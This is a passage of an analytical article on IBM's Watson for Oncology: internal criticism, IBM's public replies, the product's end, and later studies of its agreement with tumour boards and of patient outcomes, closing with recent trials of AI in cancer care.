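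Norden was just as critical of the research. In the June presentation he wrote that the system was unlikely to improve costs, quality measures or compliance with guidelines, the improvements sophisticated customers would want to see. One of the presentations described the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". STAT did not quote his reasons, but counting every treatment in the "for consideration" group as agreement would have that effect.

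Norden had recently praised the same kind of study in public. In the IBM blog post *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*, he wrote that the studies showed Watson agreeing with expert physicians "in the vast majority of cases", without telling readers that the studies' design made a bad result unlikely. The post gives only its author's job title, but IBM's author page lists it under Norden's name. It is undated, but it discusses results from a conference in early June 2017, so IBM probably published it that month, within weeks of his presentation on 26 June.

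The two documents don't contradict each other outright, since the software could often agree with doctors in studies that favoured agreement. Norden was also more open than IBM's press release in giving the low figure for stomach cancer in Korea, 49%. He told Business Insider, for *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors*, that concordance wasn't "the ultimate endpoint" IBM was interested in. But a hospital manager who read the post would have formed a much better opinion of the evidence than its author held.

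Norden also addressed the missing trials. He warned that a rigorous study would be "a very high-risk endeavor" while IBM was selling the product around the world, because it could be "embarrassing at best" and seriously damage the business at worst. Yoon Sup Choi could only guess at this motive in 2017. The slides show that a senior IBM doctor made the argument to management, but not that IBM avoided trials because of it. They also make Norden's parachute comparison hard to take seriously, since a trial of parachutes would not raise the same fear of embarrassment.

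Norden's slides suggested that the work Cota, a data company, was already doing with IBM and Hackensack Meridian could help fix Watson. He left IBM for Cota that August. His interest in Cota is a reason for some caution about his proposed remedies, but it doesn't explain away the case numbers or the complaints from Jupiter. He declined to discuss the slides with STAT.

### The replies

IBM told STAT that it had learned from its clients and had released 11 new versions of the software in the past year, adding national guidelines for several cancers. Fortune (2018) quoted a reply in which IBM said the slides were "not an accurate or timely representation". The objection about timing is fair, as the documents were a year old. Memorial Sloan Kettering's spokeswoman, Caitlin Hool, said the criticism reflected a robust process of building the software and introducing it in clinics. She called Watson's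 options safe but said the tool was not equivalent to the care her hospital delivered.

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM Watson Health refutes media reports that its product is failing*, DiSanzo wrote on 6 August that the bleeding patient was "not a real patient" and that the treatment option came from internal testing. Memorial Sloan Kettering believed the same. If so, the recommendation in this case harmed no one, and testing is meant to find such errors. But the test still showed what the software would recommend, and it is unclear whether hospitals were using the same version at the time.

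STAT found no mention of patient harm in the documents. Fortune overstated this finding when it reported that no patients were harmed. The slides reviewed the product and its training, and nobody had followed the patients to find out whether any were harmed.

IBM's internal response was closer to Norden's advice than its public replies suggest. On the day of STAT's story, Lisa Rometty, Watson Health's vice president for oncology, told staff that the software would begin to include local treatment advice and, for the first time, real patient data. STAT obtained a recording, which Becker's Hospital Review summarises in *IBM addresses Watson Health woes by adding regional treatment advice, STAT finds*. Rometty also said that oncology had missed its revenue target. IBM replied that revenue from its oncology and genomics products had doubled every year.

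On 11 August the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back oncology projects with Watson, and that no published research showed it improving patients' outcomes. Kelly replied in a blog post that the answer to whether Watson helped oncologists make better decisions had repeatedly been "a resounding 'yes'", based on peer-reviewed research and regular feedback. He also wrote that IBM's cancer tools had reached 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals and health organisations. Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* reproduces much of the post and shows that these totals cover three products together. Two weeks earlier, IBM had given STAT the figure of 230 hospitals for Watson for Oncology alone.

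Kelly's examples of benefit came mostly from the other two products. He cited a study in which Watson for Genomics found new mutations that doctors could act on in 32% of patients, and said the Department of Veterans Affairs had extended its contract for the same tool. Miliard reported in *IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage* that enrolment in breast cancer trials at the Mayo Clinic had risen by 80% after the hospital introduced Watson for Clinical Trial Matching. For Watson for Oncology, Kelly cited the work put into the product, pointing out that Memorial Sloan Kettering had trained it on 13 cancers.

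### The end of the product

IBM discontinued Watson for Genomics at the end of 2020 and also shelved Watson for Oncology, probably in the same year. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) described long-standing doubts inside the company. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, recalled recommending that the company start with narrow demonstrations, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug, and leave cancer treatment alone. "I was told I didn't understand," he said.

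IBM had by then spent more than $4 billion on companies that held medical data, billing records and diagnostic images. In January 2022 it agreed to sell part of Watson Health to the private equity firm Francisco Partners (Cordon and Kaboli, 2022), which renamed the business Merative later that year.

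## What later studies showed

In 2017, STAT found only conference abstracts on Watson for Oncology. Full papers, most of them from Asian hospitals, began to appear in early 2018, and they help settle some of the disagreements between STAT and IBM. IBM treated frequent agreement with specialists as a sign that the advice was good, while STAT's reporters wanted evidence that the software had improved doctors' decisions or helped their patients.

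### 93% agreement at Manipal

One of the first full papers came from Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared the software's advice on 638 breast cancers with the choices of the hospital's tumour board and reported 93% concordance. The board made its choices between 2014 and 2016, but the software gave all its advice in 2016.

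The first comparison produced a much lower figure. According to Coiera, the board's treatment was in the green "recommended" group in 46% of cases, and in either that group or the "for consideration" group in 73%. The researchers then asked the board to review only the cases of disagreement again, blinded, to allow for drugs and guidelines that had not existed when it first met. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence* (Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues, 2023) gives the split after this review. The patient numbers below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

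| Where the board's treatment fell | First comparison | After the second review |
|---|---|---|
| "Recommended" | 46% (293) | 62% (396) |
| "For consideration" | 27% (172) | 31% (198) |
| No agreement | 27% (172) | 7% (45) |

Nearly 130 of the 172 disagreements had become agreements. Coiera objected that reviewing only the disagreements could raise the agreement rate or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. The board had probably also changed its mind about some of the 466 patients on whom it had originally agreed with Watson, but nobody asked it to review those cases again. If it had moved away from Watson's options in one in ten of them, the final agreement rate would have been about 86%.

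The researchers had a good reason for a second look, since it would be unfair to penalize Watson for suggesting a drug that the board could not have prescribed in 2014. But they should have sent all 638 cases back. Coiera thought only the first comparison was usable, and he summarized the paper as finding that Watson and the board had recommended the same treatment in 46% of cases. That is a little harsh, because a doctor who picks a "for consideration" treatment has not rejected Watson's advice. The 73% figure is probably the fairest one to quote, provided readers know that it counts both "recommended" and "for consideration" treatments.

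When Somashekhar presented early results at a conference in December 2016, IBM reported both the original 73% agreement and the higher figure after the second review, which was then 90%. The Hospitalist gave a less flattering breakdown of the first comparison. Counting both groups, agreement was 79% for the 514 patients whose cancer had not spread to other organs and 46% for the 124 whose cancer had. Watson and the board therefore disagreed most often about patients with advanced disease, whose doctors might have had the most use for a second opinion.

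Somashekhar and colleagues concluded that Watson might be especially helpful in hospitals with few breast cancer experts. Coiera replied that they had no evidence for this, because the study measured neither how the advice affected doctors nor what happened to patients. Andrew Norden, a co-author of the paper, had written in slides for IBM's managers that the design of such studies made negative findings unlikely.

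### Agreement elsewhere

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from China, South Korea and India, none of them randomised. The doctors' choice was among the treatments the software labelled "recommended" or "for consideration" in 81.5% of 1,807 cases. It was among the "recommended" treatments in 52.7% of 2,463 cases.

The two rates cover different patients because a Korean study of 656 people had enough detail only for the strict count. Seven of the studies reported every category, which allows a cleaner comparison. Among their 1,738 patients, the doctors' choice was green in 55% of cases, "for consideration" in 29%, and red in 10%. Watson did not offer it in the remaining 6%.

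The 81.5% figure also has problems. Zhou and colleagues' own counts by cancer stage add up to 1,522 matches, which would be 84%. More importantly, they must have used Manipal's score from after the second review. They counted 792 matches among 890 breast cancer cases, 638 of which came from Manipal. With Manipal's original 466 matches, the total could not have exceeded 718 even if Watson had agreed with the doctors on every other patient. Using the original score would lower the combined rate in the seven complete studies from 84% to about 77%. Oehring and colleagues later pooled 18 studies of decision support for cancer, and their figures work out to 73%.

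Agreement between doctors and Watson varied widely by type of cancer. Wu and colleagues list a Chinese study in which it ranged from 12% for 42 stomach cancers to 96% for 24 ovarian cancers. The low figure for stomach cancer partly reflects differences in treatment between countries. Chinese and Korean doctors often prescribe S-1, a chemotherapy capsule that American doctors seldom use. In *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019) found that the team at Gil Medical Centre in South Korea chose S-1 alone for 19 of the 38 patients on whom it disagreed with Watson's first choice. In most of those 19 cases, Watson recommended chemotherapy combined with radiation, as is usual in the United States.

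Changes in insurance coverage can alter how often Watson and doctors agree, even if the software stays the same. Wu and colleagues describe a Korean study of colon cancer in which agreement on metastatic cases fell from 64% to 20% after the national insurer began to pay for newer biological drugs. Watson had kept recommending the older chemotherapy, so its advice was now out of date for Korea. The earlier 64% agreement rate did not indicate that this would happen.

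Some disagreements showed a weakness in Watson's advice. Zhou and colleagues describe a Chinese patient who had lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson recommended standard chemotherapy and radiation, which could have made the tuberculosis spread rapidly and kill the patient. The doctors treated the infection first. In the same study of 149 patients, however, adding two drugs that are common in China to Watson's options would have raised agreement from 66% to 93%. Concordance rates, including the 33% that STAT quoted from Copenhagen, don't distinguish dangerous recommendations from disagreements over drugs missing from Watson's options.

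The Korean evidence also complicates the complaint that Watson was too American. Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019), in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, checked 69 cases against the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network's guidelines. The Korean team's choices followed the guidelines in 97% of cases, and Watson's "recommended" options did so in 88%. Yet Watson's advice agreed with the team's in only 46% of cases on the strict count and 87% on the wide one. American guidelines often allow several treatments, and Watson ranked them differently from the Korean team. Kim and colleagues attributed this to Watson's training at Memorial Sloan Kettering, which supports STAT's finding that the rankings reflected one hospital's preferences.

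A New Jersey study by McNamara and colleagues provides smaller-scale evidence of the same pattern. One of its three breast cancer specialists, who had previously worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering, chose Watson's green options in 84% of cases, compared with 75% for the other two. With only three doctors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### A blind comparison in Bangkok

At Bumrungrad in Bangkok, Suwanvecho and colleagues tried to find out who was right when Watson and the doctors disagreed. They assembled 313 pairs, each with a green option from Watson and the treatment the hospital's doctors had given in 2017 or 2018. In 166 pairs the treatments were identical and were not reviewed. For the other 147, staff concealed the source of each treatment, and four of the hospital's cancer specialists discussed whether it was acceptable.

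| Cancer | Pairs | Identical | Only Watson's unacceptable | Only the hospital's unacceptable | Both unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 126 | 44 | 18 | 15 | 18 |
| Lung | 88 | 48 | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Colon | 70 | 54 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Rectum | 29 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 313 | 166 | 47 | 19 | 28 |

The panel accepted both treatments in the remaining 53 pairs. It preferred Watson's in 18 and the hospital's in 14, and had no preference in 21.

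The panel rejected 75 of Watson's options (24%) and 47 of the hospital's treatments (15%). The software did about as well as the doctors on breast cancer and clearly worse on lung and colon cancer. The panel considered Watson's chemotherapy too toxic for a 75-year-old with lung cancer. In another lung cancer case, it objected to bevacizumab, the drug in the bleeding case from Norden's slides, because of the risk of bleeding and the cost. But Watson sometimes did better. The hospital had given a woman with a large breast tumour only hormone treatment, and the panel agreed with Watson's recommendation of chemotherapy.

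Several features of the study favoured the hospital. The panel worked there and defined "acceptable" as complying with the hospital's practice. Its members may have recognised their colleagues' habits even with the labels removed. Other features favoured Watson. The researchers left out cases in which its advice was unavailable in Thailand and counted a match with any green option as identical. IBM paid for the study and employed several of its authors, so the unfavourable result for lung and colon cancer is more convincing than it would be from a critic.

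The totals also count all 166 identical treatments as acceptable. The panel rejected both treatments in 28 of the pairs it did see, sometimes because practice had changed by the 2019 review, so it would probably have rejected a few of the identical ones too. That would raise both error rates without changing the gap between them.

In this study, an unacceptable treatment was one that broke with local practice, which could be because the drug cost too much, so the results don't support the idea that Watson's advice was generally dangerous. They are still awkward for IBM because Bumrungrad's doctors were already making fewer unacceptable choices than the software. The doctors could gain from it only by spotting its good suggestions and ignoring the rest, and Suwanvecho and colleagues did not test whether the doctors could do that.

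### Decisions and survival

The New Jersey study came closer to testing how doctors use the advice. McNamara and colleagues gave written breast cancer cases to three breast cancer specialists and ten oncologists who mainly treated other cancers, and asked them to choose a treatment before and after seeing Watson's options. The specialists hardly changed their choices. The other doctors, described as novices in the paper, revised 39% of their decisions. The share of their choices that Watson listed as "recommended" or "for consideration" rose from 75.5% to 95.3%.

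McNamara and colleagues concluded that Watson had improved the novices' decisions, but they had measured how closely the novices followed its recommendations. In the case of the 66-year-old woman, where all three specialists disagreed with Watson, a novice who switched from a specialist's choice to Watson's would have counted as an improvement. Across all their reviews, the specialists chose a treatment from Watson's "not recommended" group 12% of the time, so Watson's recommendations were not a reliable standard for judging other doctors' decisions.

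The result does show that non-specialists are willing to follow such software, at least on paper, as the doctors at UB Songdo in Mongolia reportedly did with real patients. But the doctors in New Jersey saw survival figures from Cota's database alongside Watson's options, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Its authors included employees of both companies, among them Norden, who by then worked at Cota.

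In real clinics the effect seems to have been smaller. Oehring and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Xu and others of 1,977 breast cancer patients in China, whose doctors changed their treatment decisions in 5% of cases after reading Watson's advice. Suwanvecho and colleagues add that compliance with guidelines rose from 89% to 97%. Changing 5% of decisions cannot raise compliance by eight points among all the patients, so the compliance figures must describe a smaller group. A few dozen better decisions among 2,000 patients would still be a real benefit, if following the guidelines more closely helped them.

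A few studies looked at survival. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) followed 235 patients with stomach cancer in Qingdao for *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*. The 128 patients whose treatment matched one of Watson's acceptable options lived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the other 107. Tian and colleagues took this as confirmation that such software is safe and effective.

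Watson had no part in treating the patients in this study. Doctors entered their cases into the software afterwards, so the study compares two groups of patients who received ordinary care. At most, it could show that the treatments on Watson's list were better than the ones missing from it.

Even that is doubtful. In the group whose treatment matched Watson's advice, 21% of patients had stage I or II cancer, compared with 8% in the other group. After adjusting for stage and two features of the tumour, Tian and colleagues still found that the death rate in the matching group was 37% of the rate in the other, so stage does not explain the whole difference. But they could not adjust for every other reason a doctor might depart from standard treatment, such as what a patient can afford. Of the 107 patients whose treatment did not match, 55 had received a combination of S-1 and oxaliplatin that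 Watson did not offer. Tian and colleagues consider it as safe and effective as the alternatives and wanted IBM to add it. If they are right, the choice of drugs did not shorten those patients' lives, and something else about the patients must explain much of the gap. Among patients with stage IV disease, survival did not differ significantly between the two groups.

*Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* (2020) reports a similar survival advantage, with no more than three years of follow-up, and more cautiously concludes that a large randomised trial is necessary. Such a trial would randomly assign patients or hospitals to have Watson's advice or not, then compare how the patients fared. With enough patients, random assignment would spread those with early cancers and those from poorer families about evenly between the groups.

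Nobody appears to have published such a trial of Watson for Oncology. Only three of the 31 studies in Oehring and colleagues' review were prospective, and all three tested other systems. Wu and colleagues found 26 studies of Watson, all retrospective or observational. Both teams searched for studies of agreement or accuracy, so they could have missed a trial that measured only survival. But in an IBM-funded paper published in January 2021, when IBM had probably already shelved the product, Suwanvecho and colleagues still described studies of long-term outcomes as future work.

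### Testing cancer software in 2026

Large trials of artificial intelligence in cancer care are feasible. In January 2026 Gommers and colleagues published *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in The Lancet, reporting a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using the software detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with the software, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Swedish researchers tested whether the software helped, whereas Norden had compared a trial of Watson to a trial of parachutes, implying that the value of better information was too obvious to test.

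Screening is easier to test in a trial than treatment advice. Every woman has the same examination, and a missed cancer usually becomes apparent within a few years. A trial of treatment advice has to cover many cancers and drugs, and the software may change before the results arrive. These are reasons to start with one cancer and a few common decisions.

Researchers testing language models as treatment advisers have mostly gone back to measuring concordance. A July 2026 review by Wu and colleagues includes 15 such studies, nearly all of them on versions of ChatGPT. All 15 scored the models by how well they agreed with a tumour board, and eight used 20 patients or fewer. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 16% in a study of ten breast cancer patients, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus scored 93% in a study of 171 men with prostate cancer. These models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide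 to what current models can do.

Some newer studies ask experts to rate the advice on a five-point scale, which at least lets them penalize a small difference in dose less than a dangerous drug. Wu and colleagues also describe a test of GPT-4o on 138 patients with soft tissue sarcoma, a cancer of tissues such as muscle and fat. Experts largely agreed with the advice but found invented information and treatments in the wrong order. Unlike Watson's advice, a language model's answer can also change with the wording of the request. In one lung cancer study, including the guidelines in the request improved agreement.

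Wu and colleagues accepted only studies that measured agreement or accuracy, so their review cannot show how common other kinds of test have become. But newer work outside the review follows much the same pattern. The preprint *High Concordance Between GPT-4o and Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decisions in Breast Cancer* compares the model with a tumour board's past decisions, as the Manipal study did with Watson. *Integrating Large Language Models with Deep Learning* (2026) describes a breast cancer system that its developers expect to help less experienced doctors choose treatments, but they have not yet tested it on data from several hospitals.
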